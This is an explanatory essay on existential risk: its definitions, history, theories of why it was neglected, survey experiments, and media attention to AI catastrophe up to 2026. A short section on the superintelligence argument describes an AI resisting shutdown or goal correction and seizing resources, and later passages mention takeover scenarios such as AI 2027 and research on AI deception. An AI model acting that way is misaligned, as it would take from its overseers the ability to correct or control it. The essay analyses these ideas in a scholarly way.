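# Public and academic attention to existential risk since the rise of advanced AI

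## What existential risk is, and who studied it before 2022

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a catastrophe that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. Researchers who study it discuss nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and, increasingly, advanced artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the subject in *Existential Risks* (2002), and for the next twenty years a small circle of academics, mostly in Britain and the United States, did most of the work on it. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, newspapers, pollsters and university departments that had never dealt with the possibility of a catastrophe caused by AI began to do so. How much attention has grown and whether it will last depend partly on what one counts, and people use several of the key terms loosely.

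### Two definitions and a dispute

Bostrom classified risks by scope and intensity. A risk's scope is personal, local or global, depending on whether it affects one person, a local group or all of humanity. Its intensity is "endurable" if people can recover from the harm or find ways of living with it, and "terminal" if the harm kills its victims or cripples them for good. A stolen car, for example, is a personal and endurable harm, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom wrote that a bad outcome from such a risk would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

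Humanity could therefore survive an existential catastrophe, and some enormous disasters do not qualify as one. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable risks, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. He also classed a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as endurable, but not an all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

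Bostrom judges whether something is an existential risk by the best estimate people can make at the time. He therefore counts the first atomic bomb test as the first human-made existential risk. Some of the scientists who built the bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that this could not have happened.

A wider term, "global catastrophic risk", came into use six years later with *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a collection of essays by 25 experts. It means the risk of an event that kills a significant share of humanity or gravely harms well-being worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. On its *Global Catastrophic Risks* page, which introduced the book to the public, the Future of Humanity Institute said that an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people would be large enough to qualify, but an earthquake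 that kills 10,000 would not. The institute declined to set a threshold between those two figures.

That influenza pandemic is an example of a global catastrophe that is not existential. Ten million deaths would be horrific, but they would be just over 0.1 per cent of the people now alive, and they would not stop the survivors from rebuilding.

Scholars dispute both definitions. For global catastrophes, they disagree mostly about the threshold. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, cite authors who set it at the deaths of one million people, a tenth of the world's population, or a quarter of it. With eight billion people alive, the highest threshold is about 2,000 times the lowest.

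People disagree more fundamentally about what existential risk means. Many people use the term only for extinction. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, pointed out that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge did so on its own website, in conflict with Bostrom's definition. Everyone understands the narrow definition, but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why it is inadequate. Humanity will go extinct eventually, if only because the universe will become too cold for life, so the catastrophe must be *premature* extinction. It would also not be alarming in itself if our descendants evolved into a different species. The definition can be revised to deal with both problems, but it still excludes outcomes that researchers fear about as much, such as a nuclear war whose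 survivors live at subsistence level forever, or a world dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. Greaves therefore explores definitions that include any event about as bad as premature extinction. These work only if premature extinction is in fact enormously bad, which she notes some philosophers doubt.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticize the word "potential" in definitions of existential risk. They argue that it makes a seemingly neutral definition depend on a particular vision of a good future. Bostrom (2013), for example, counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this would put a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology in the same category as one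 that died in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would agree, and they want researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of which future would be best.

Researchers can measure attention without settling this dispute, but it affects how to interpret their measurements. Poll results on "extinction", for example, cover only part of what philosophers mean by "existential risk".

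### Attention, concern and priority

People who say that the public "cares more" about AI risk than it used to may mean attention, concern or priority. *Attention* is how much people talk about, search for, publish on or fund a subject, whatever they think of it. *Concern* is the share of people who say they are worried about a risk when asked. *Priority* is how high people rank a subject against others when they have to choose.

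Suppose a polling company calls a nurse and asks whether she is worried about extinction from AI. She sincerely says yes, though she has never searched for the subject online, bought a book about it or given money to anyone who works on it. When the interviewer then asks her to rank ten issues, she puts the cost of living first, health care second and AI tenth.

The nurse counts as worried in the figures for concern, does not appear in the search data, and counts in the ranking as someone for whom AI matters least. These results are consistent with each other, and there is no reason to think she was insincere on the telephone. An open-ended question would probably have missed her worry too, because respondents are given no list of answers and mention only what comes to mind.

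Attention can also grow without concern. A columnist who writes every week that talk of extinction is nonsense, or a professor who publishes a refutation, adds to attention but not to concern. A jump in news coverage is therefore poor evidence that people are afraid. Even when a large majority in a poll say they are worried, that is poor evidence that anyone would change their vote over the issue.

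### The atomic scientists and after

People have always told stories about the end of the world. In the older ones, as Beard and colleagues note, humanity nearly always continues, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or in the next turn of a cosmic cycle. The idea that our species might go extinct from natural causes is much more recent. It owed a lot to the discovery of fossils, which showed that other species had gone extinct. Novelists took up the idea before scientists did. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), a plague and other disasters kill everyone but the narrator.

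By 1945, a group of scientists at the University of Chicago who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, had come to dread the result. In June of that year they helped to put forward the Franck report, which argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan and predicted an arms race. Four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, they published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the project, drew the Doomsday Clock for its cover in 1947, set to seven minutes to midnight. The editor moved it to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet test. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists issued a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". The manifesto led to the Pugwash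 Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk to each other from 1957.

These people wanted public attention, and during surges of nuclear fear they had plenty of it. They focused on nuclear danger and did not study existential risk as a general class. The environmental writers of the following decades, from Rachel Carson on pesticides to the Club of Rome on the limits to growth, mostly focused on a different danger.

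According to Beard and colleagues, Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) was the first non-fiction book to sort through the whole range of possible catastrophes. Asimov was a novelist and populariser of science, and an academic field formed around the subject more than twenty years later.

Bostrom's paper appeared in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. He argued for treating these dangers together because ordinary ways of managing risk fail for all of them. Societies learned to cope with car accidents, epidemics and poisonous foods by trial and error, but no one would be left to learn from an extinction. He also ranked the ways intelligent life might end suddenly, roughly by probability, though he offered the order only as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and the possibility that we live in a computer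 simulation and someone shuts it down third. "Badly programmed superintelligence" was fourth, just ahead of an engineered virus.

### How AI came onto the list

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and the argument that it could be an existential risk has two parts. The first goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed every human at such tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, until human intelligence was far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He also saw that it might go badly, and Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes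 him in 1959 on the choice between a utopia and "the extermination of the human race". The second part concerns the goals such a machine would have, and its fullest early statement is Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. He also argues that very different final goals require some of the same means, because a machine can seldom achieve its goal if someone switches it off or rewrites the goal, and more resources nearly always help. Together, the two parts imply that a superintelligence with a carelessly specified goal would have reason to resist correction and take what people need to live, even if it bore them no malice. In 2002, Bostrom gave the example of a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and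 converts the solar system into a giant calculator to do so, killing the person who asked.

### Institutes and books

By the time Bostrom set out this argument in full, organisations already existed to work on it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) begins its account of them with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. The institute first aimed to build a safe superintelligence, but later turned to the dangers of building one at all. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study a broader set of questions about humanity's prospects, including AI. In July 2008 it hosted a conference on global catastrophic risks, with the stated aim of raising academic interest in "this neglected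 area". It closed in 2024.

Three more institutes followed: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and the Future of Life Institute. Much of the early money came from people who got rich in technology. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, lists the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders of the first groups that worked on AI. Tallinn also co-founded the Cambridge centre. Cremer and Kemp report that the Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Elon Musk.

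The astronomer Martin Rees, a co-editor of *The Era of Global Risk*, had meanwhile shown that books on the subject could sell. In 2003 he put the odds that our present civilisation would survive the century at no better than fifty-fifty. He had meant to call his book *Our Final Century?*, but the British publisher removed the question mark and the American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*.

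Two later books reached a wide public. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) drew together the argument about AI, and Bill Gates and Musk both praised it. Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed, though AI was also making striking advances around that time. *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, covered the whole range of dangers and assessed them one at a time. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, treat it as one of the clearest statements of that approach. They also report that critics of the approach wanted existential risk studied the way ordinary disasters are. Disaster researchers examine the hazard, such as a virus or an eruption, but also who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are and how well their institutions respond.

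Such criticism was a sign that the field was opening up beyond a small group. Bostrom had coined the term, co-edited the first survey, founded a leading institute and written the best-known book. In May 2021 Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations for his papers of 2002 and 2013 together, and 24 for a 2018 paper that proposed a different framework. The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because the older papers had years longer to collect citations. Still, they found no rival definition of existential risk with comparable reach.

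The number of publications was rising by then, from about ten a year in 2010. *The Era of Global Risk* went to press in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, so it describes the field just before the wider public took an interest. Its editors describe a subject that had grown considerably but was still "surprisingly small and neglected". They also feared that it was already starting to split between people who worked on environmental dangers and people who worked on technology.

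## Why the subject was neglected: theories and experiments

Bostrom had made the same complaint ten years earlier. In August 2012 he searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for the phrases "dung beetle", "Star Trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". His 2013 paper included a bar chart of how many papers each search returned, and "human extinction" returned the fewest. He gave no exact figures, only bars on a scale that runs to 1,000. An earlier draft of the chart used "snowboarding" instead of "Star Trek".

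Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* mocked the comparison as "amusingly wrong-headed", because somebody will make a life's work of any topic that exists. The criticism is fair but limited. Someone free to choose any comparison can make almost any subject look neglected, and dung beetles matter to ecologists. The search phrase is a more serious weakness, because a paper on nuclear winter or engineered viruses need not contain the words "human extinction". Bostrom acknowledged in a note that a great deal of academic work bears on individual existential risks.

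A recount shows that the comparison depends heavily on the search terms. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019) appeared on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has supplied much of the early money and staff for work on existential risk. It reports a Google Scholar search from February 2019 for work published since 2018, which returned 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for "human extinction". Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the extinction total to 940, and adding asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180. Excluding entries that were only citations reduced the dung beetle results to 1,080, fewer than for extinction. However, in a sample of the results, all the dung beetle papers were about beetles, while many of the others were unrelated to existential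 risk.

The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that few academics wrote about extinction as a subject in its own right. It cannot measure what governments and others outside universities spent on preventing extinction.

Diplomats, too, seldom discussed any danger except nuclear war as an existential risk. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the United Nations Digital Library and found 97 mentions of existential risks. Nuclear war accounted for 67 of them (69 per cent), and the other 30 covered all other dangers and existential risk as a category. Boyd and Wilson want UN members to address AI, synthetic biology and supervolcanoes as they already do nuclear war and asteroids. These counts do not measure how much the UN does about each danger, since its agencies work constantly on pandemics and climate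 change but seldom describe either as a threat to human survival.

### A good that nobody has reason to buy

Economists can explain underspending on safety from extinction by the fact that this safety is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's safety leaves no less for anyone else. Whoever pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit, so people buy too little.

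Suppose the world consists of 100 countries of equal size, and a programme to prevent engineered pandemics would cost $10 billion. The reduction in risk would be worth $200 billion to the people now alive, or $2 billion to each country. If each government looks after only its own citizens, none will pay $10 billion to gain $2 billion, and the world forgoes a net gain of $190 billion. A treaty that split the cost equally would require $100 million from each country, a twentieth of what it gains, but each government would do better still if the other 99 paid and it did not.

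The benefit also spans generations. If the present generation would gain $200 billion from the programme and nine later generations would each gain as much, it is worth $2 trillion in all. If its price rose to $300 billion, even a world government would turn it down if it counted only living people, and those who would gain the other $1.8 trillion cannot yet contribute. Bostrom remarks that future people would gladly pay "astronomical sums" for a little more safety if there were any way to trade with them. Politicians look even less far ahead. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) notes that voters will not reward a leader who spends money today to prevent a disaster in half a century, so the leader leaves the problem to a successor.

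A country large enough to hold a quarter of the world's wealth would gain about $50 billion from the original programme and would pay for it alone, even though every country would benefit. This may partly explain why asteroid defence has fared better than most such work. Bostrom observes that any state with a space industry could build a defence system without anyone's permission. Arms races and dangerous research are harder to address, because a single country that refuses to join can undo the efforts of the rest.

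This theory, though, explains the lack of funding and policy much better than the lack of attention. Writing a paper or a newspaper column about extinction takes few resources, and the writer gets the credit. A stable climate is also a global public good that spans generations, and countries have spent too little on it, as the theory predicts. Yet thousands of researchers have studied climate change, and it has been front-page news for decades.

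### Dangers that nobody remembers

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter on biases that might distort judgments of global risks, illustrates it with English words of three or more letters. Most people think that a random word is more likely to start with R than to have R as its third letter, because they can search their memory by first letter, but R is more common in third place. The same habit affects how people prepare for disasters. Many who live on flood plains refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised, and they struggle to imagine a flood worse than those they have seen. People may also underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody has seen it happen.

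Yudkowsky also discusses scope neglect, the tendency for concern to grow much more slowly than the size of a harm. In one experiment, researchers asked people what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People seem to picture a single oil-soaked bird and decide what to pay based on that image. He thinks people react even more strangely to extinction, and that those who would never hurt a child hear about the end of the species and say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive.

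The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener combined these habits with a failure of the law in what he calls "the tragedy of the uncommons". He set it out in a 2016 article and in a lecture at the Cambridge centre, and CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* summarises the lecture. The name plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which herders or fishers each take too much from a resource they share. Societies can learn from experience to prevent that, but they get no such practice with rare catastrophes. People underrate a danger they have never experienced, which Wiener calls the unavailability heuristic, and they grow numb as the number of possible victims rises. The law also fails to deter whoever creates the danger, because the catastrophe might leave no court to punish them.

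LawAI, a legal research institute, applies the point about deterrence to AI companies. If a system did enough harm to bankrupt its developer or stop the courts from functioning, nobody could collect damages, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter the developer from risking such harm. LawAI proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Wiener told the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that public reaction to a crisis often spurs governments to regulate a risk. A catastrophe that can happen only once may come without a smaller accident first to prompt that reaction.

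Psychologists have good evidence of these biases from studies involving words, floods and birds, but it is harder to show that the biases explain the neglect of extinction. Films about murderous machines are vivid and easy to recall, so the availability heuristic could just as well make people worry too much. Davies and Roy-Stang, who discuss how such biases could affect views of AI, note that attitudes range from total support to total opposition. A bias that pushed everyone in the same direction would not produce this range.

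*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that most people do not think extinction very unlikely. This is evidence against the theory that people neglect extinction because they cannot imagine it, since people who could not imagine it should think it very unlikely. In July 2022, the median estimate among 185 Americans surveyed online was a 5 per cent chance of extinction within a hundred years. Among 143 Chinese respondents in February 2023, the median for this century was 15 per cent. Ninety-two per cent of the Americans thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk, and 63 per cent agreed that doing so should be society's very highest priority.

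A later sample of 251 Americans ranked eight social problems. On average, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Respondents also disagreed more about where to rank extinction than any other problem.

Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority. The median American answer was 30 per cent, six times the median estimate of its actual likelihood. They then tried to change such priorities in two experiments. In one, with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This was meant to make the scale of extinction harder to miss, and it lowered the median probability that people required from 20 per cent to 9.5. But it had no detectable effect on how they would divide resources between extinction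 and problems such as health care and homelessness. In the other experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. Most passed the practice trials, and the researchers then told them to reason this way about extinction. Their priorities were the same as those of people without the training, though their median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5 per cent instead of 12.

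Scope neglect is real, but correcting for it did not change what people wanted to fund. People may also have had little idea how small the field was. The median respondent in July 2022 guessed that the world already spent 2 per cent of its income on reducing extinction risk, which would be about $2 trillion a year, and thought it should spend 11 per cent.

### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

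People might also give extinction little attention because they do not regard it as a special kind of disaster. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He expected most people to think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing everybody also prevents the lives of all the people who would have been born later.

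Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested his guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99 to 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

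The researchers varied the story to find out why people answered as they did. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe killed nobody but left people unable to have children. Some participants read a reminder that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to a long future. Others read that this future would be free of war, crime and depression. The researchers tested all the versions on 1,251 British adults and 855 Americans. They tested only the plain and utopian versions on 196 Oxford students and on 71 people, recruited mostly through effective altruism channels, who named existential risk as their most important cause.

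Percentage who found extinction uniquely bad:

| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Catastrophe sterilises people | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Kills people, with a reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Kills people, but survival leads to utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

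Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues think that respondents focus on the victims, and a disaster that kills 80 per cent of people already claims most of the victims that extinction would. More respondents considered the fate of the species when the scenario involved zebras, or sterility instead of death, although the American result for sterility fell just short of statistical significance. A reminder about the far future alone roughly doubled the share in both countries. Many people apparently had not thought about the far future, rather than having weighed it and dismissed it. However, a reminder can also hint at the answer the researcher has in mind, so some of the increase may be due to politeness.

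The percentages exclude everyone who ranked the outcomes in a different order. In the plain version, that was 17 per cent of the British sample and 34 per cent of the Oxford students. The 86 per cent figure for committed people is based on 28 answers. It still suggests that they are more likely than the public to believe extinction is uniquely bad, but they may have come to believe this after joining the movement.

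Lacking this belief also does not necessarily lead people to neglect extinction. In a separate survey by the same team, 78 per cent of 183 Americans called extinction bad, and on average they rated work to prevent it as more important to fund than other areas of government, such as education and health care. This seems inconsistent with the later ranking, where it came sixth out of eight. The most likely reason is the format, since it is easier to put survival ahead of "other areas of government" than ahead of poverty and homelessness when each is listed separately.

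### A subject without a department

Academics also have incentives to study established subjects. Dung beetles have interested naturalists for centuries, and *Spatial and temporal trends in dung beetle research* (Hemmings, Evans and Andrew, 2025) notes that they captivated the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre in the 1800s. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* points out that a student who wants to study them today can take some traps and follow a professor to a nearby national park. Human extinction was harder to start studying because few classes taught it, hardly anyone had listed its open questions, and the field had few reliable methods.

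Bostrom blamed the neglect on the number of disciplines involved and the lack of "plug-and-play" methods. Researchers can't collect data on human extinctions the way seismologists can on thousands of earthquakes. Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because anyone looking back will find that their species has survived, however dangerous its history was. Bostrom also feared that any new funding would go to lesser risks that established disciplines could study with familiar tools.

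Scholars had mostly left the distant future to theologians and novelists, and AI's association with science fiction was a particular handicap. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The following year Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published an article called *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He had asked fellows of the main American AI association when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 92.5 per cent said that it was more than 25 years away or would never come. His question was about timing, however, and superintelligence could still be a threat if it took more than 25 years to arrive.

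A doctoral student who needed a job would have had reason to heed such remarks. There is little direct evidence of how many people wanted to work on the subject but decided against it. Some scholars may have disliked the field more than its subject. Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's dominant approach does not represent what most of humanity wants, and a historian of famine who agreed with them could study catastrophe without calling it existential risk.

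### The case that people were right to ignore it

All of these explanations assume that people should have paid more attention, but perhaps extinction was too unlikely to deserve it. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to miss the threat or fail to respond in time. The review nevertheless accepts that some potential catastrophes are large enough.

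A low probability of extinction is by itself a weak reason to neglect the subject. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Published probabilities are often much higher. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction every year, which comes to 9.5 per cent over a century. The figure was used to decide how much to discount the future and is not a measurement. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 specialists whose median estimate for this century was 6 per cent.

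Phillips-Robins quotes the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who argue that putting probabilities on catastrophic pandemics, nuclear annihilation or "our subjection to robots" misleads people, and that we can discuss these only by telling stories. His reply draws on Milton Friedman, who argued that people behave as if they had probabilities whether or not they state them. Someone who takes the New York subway to work treats the chance of a terrorist attack that day as negligible. A government that spends nothing on a danger likewise acts as if the risk were negligible. I. J. Good could not have given a reliable probability for his intelligence explosion, but policymakers still had to decide whether to do anything about it. This is a good answer for governments but less help to a researcher who has to get a paper past a referee.

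The philosopher David Thorstad attacks a different part of the case, the enormous value claimed for reducing the risk. Bostrom had put humanity's potential at 10^16 future lives or more, which makes even a tiny reduction in risk look more valuable than almost anything else. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), Thorstad points out that such figures assume a long future, and that a high risk makes a long future unlikely. If each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and the probability of extinction in each century is *r*, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + …, which sums to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. When *r* is one in five, the expected value is 4*v*, the value of four centuries.

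Suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without changing the risk in later centuries. The gain is exactly *fv*. Eliminating all risk this century (*f* = 1) is therefore worth one extra century of human life, however high *r* is. That is perhaps ten billion lives, a million times fewer than 10^16.

The larger figure could still be right if the danger is temporary. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair, which cannot stay where it is but could travel safely for a very long time once in space. If humanity has to get through only a few dangerous centuries before a very safe era, surviving them is worth nearly the whole future. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect such an era.

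In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden accept that future people count, and ask whether preventing extinction is the only way to affect how many there will be. They compare it with other measures that affect population, including bed nets, changes in fertility norms and a larger supply of natural resources. If someone saved by a bed net has descendants, the benefit can also last for generations. Preventing extinction may then be one good investment among several.

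A society can also afford only so many programmes to avert catastrophes, because each one reduces the income left for everything else. Ten programmes that each took a tenth of national income would leave people nothing to live on. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a society may therefore be right not to avert some catastrophes, even if each programme would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

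These arguments give good reason to doubt that preventing extinction should come before everything else. They do much less to justify spending almost nothing on it, since a handful of institutes would use very little of a country's national income. They also explain the neglect poorly. Most people who ignored the subject did not do so because they had calculated its value and judged it too low, and Thorstad was replying to claims that few people outside the field had heard.

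A better defence is that much of the neglect was only apparent. Atomic scientists, arms-control negotiators and climatologists worked on potential existential risks for decades without using the term, and the UN count shows that nuclear war dominated official discussion of survival. Yet even large bodies of work can miss the extremes. Phillips-Robins reports that some of the models used in the American government's estimate of the cost of carbon emissions leave out extreme outcomes from warming, and that no public regulatory assessment had tried to value pandemic mitigation or the regulation of misaligned general AI. Bostrom wondered whether extinction had been the main worry even of the peace movement, whose members might have feared nuclear war just as much had they known a few people would survive. The defence is still strong for nuclear war but weak for superintelligence, which had no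 comparable older literature under another name.

### Which explanations fit the change

A good explanation of the earlier neglect should help to explain why attention rose after AI improved. The public-goods argument does not, because safety from extinction was as much a public good in 2024 as in 2004. It can, however, explain why spending might lag behind attention.

Scope neglect and a focus on immediate victims have the same difficulty, because human psychology did not change in late 2022. There is also little sign that people suddenly came to think extinction more likely. Coleman and colleagues report a median American estimate of 5 per cent in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and 5 per cent again in March 2024. The comparison is rough, because these were small online samples and a March 2023 question that listed AI among the possible causes produced a median of 12 per cent without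 the training.

Availability fits better, although people had no AI catastrophe to remember. The possible cause of one became much easier to picture once anybody with a web browser could watch a machine write an essay. Programmers had been able to use closely related models for months before ChatGPT without much public alarm, which suggests that familiarity mattered as well as technical progress. Bostrom had thought that a major disaster short of extinction might one day increase support for reducing existential risk. Covid-19 was such a disaster, with an estimated death toll of 22 million by 2022, but ChatGPT seems to have done more to raise public interest in existential risk. News coverage may then have reinforced itself through an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible.

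Some of the academic obstacles also became smaller. In 2010, researchers who wanted to know whether an advanced AI would deceive people or resist correction had no such system to test. By 2023 they could run experiments on existing systems, and the subject sounded less like science fiction. Researchers studying supervolcanoes or nuclear war gained no comparable way to run experiments. If the lack of systems to test was an important obstacle, work on AI risk should have grown much faster than work on other existential risks.

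The same pattern would appear if the earlier neglect had been reasonable. Someone who ignored superintelligence in 2010 because it seemed remote, and took an interest when machines began to pass professional exams, changed their mind for a good reason. Such a person is hard to distinguish from someone who was merely struck by a vivid demonstration, because capable AI is both vivid and informative. The timing of their interest helps somewhat to tell them apart. People who follow the evidence should become more interested as the systems improve, even in months without a famous product launch or a public warning, and should stay interested when news coverage fades.

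## Warnings, news coverage and online searches since ChatGPT

By that test, the record since 2022 is mixed. Attention to AI catastrophe has come in bursts, mostly soon after a product launch or a public warning, and died down for long stretches while AI systems kept improving. The biggest burst so far came in September 2026. It began when a little-known 27-year-old researcher resigned with a message that better-known scientists had been repeating for years.

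### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which AI researchers and company heads called for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. No leading company paused. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes a wave of media attention to human extinction after the letter, but attention was already growing before it. One of the paper's examples, a column by Ezra Klein in the New York Times, appeared on 12 March, before both the letter and GPT-4. Later that month Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine that six months was far too little and that the world should shut down the training of more powerful models. Other researchers, among them Timnit Gebru, wanted the debate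 to return to harms that AI was already causing.

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Researchers use the term "p(doom)" for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster.

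The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as pandemics and nuclear war are. They included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. None of these four had signed the pause letter. Signing the statement did not commit anyone to a policy, whereas those who signed the letter were asking companies to do something specific, which gave people who shared the worry a reason to hold back.

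By the autumn, heads of government were discussing the subject. Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

### The quieter period

Interest then declined. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike left the company, where they had together led a team working on how to control superintelligence. Lichtenberg thinks much of the public took their departures for an internal company story, a continuation of the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him.

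Governments also shifted their focus away from safety. In February 2025, France hosted the second major summit after Bletchley, in Paris. It named the meeting the AI Action Summit, and safety was one of several themes. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and Britain, which had both signed the Bletchley declaration fifteen months earlier, declined to sign the one in Paris.

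Warnings continued in 2025 with two widely read publications. In April a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. In one of its two endings, the resulting systems kill nearly everyone. In September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. Neither publication had as large an effect as what followed a year later.

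### The warnings of 2026

In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a "flood of accessible content" about AI disaster and a political fight around it. Political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump were calling people who worked on AI safety "doomers" and accusing them of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic.

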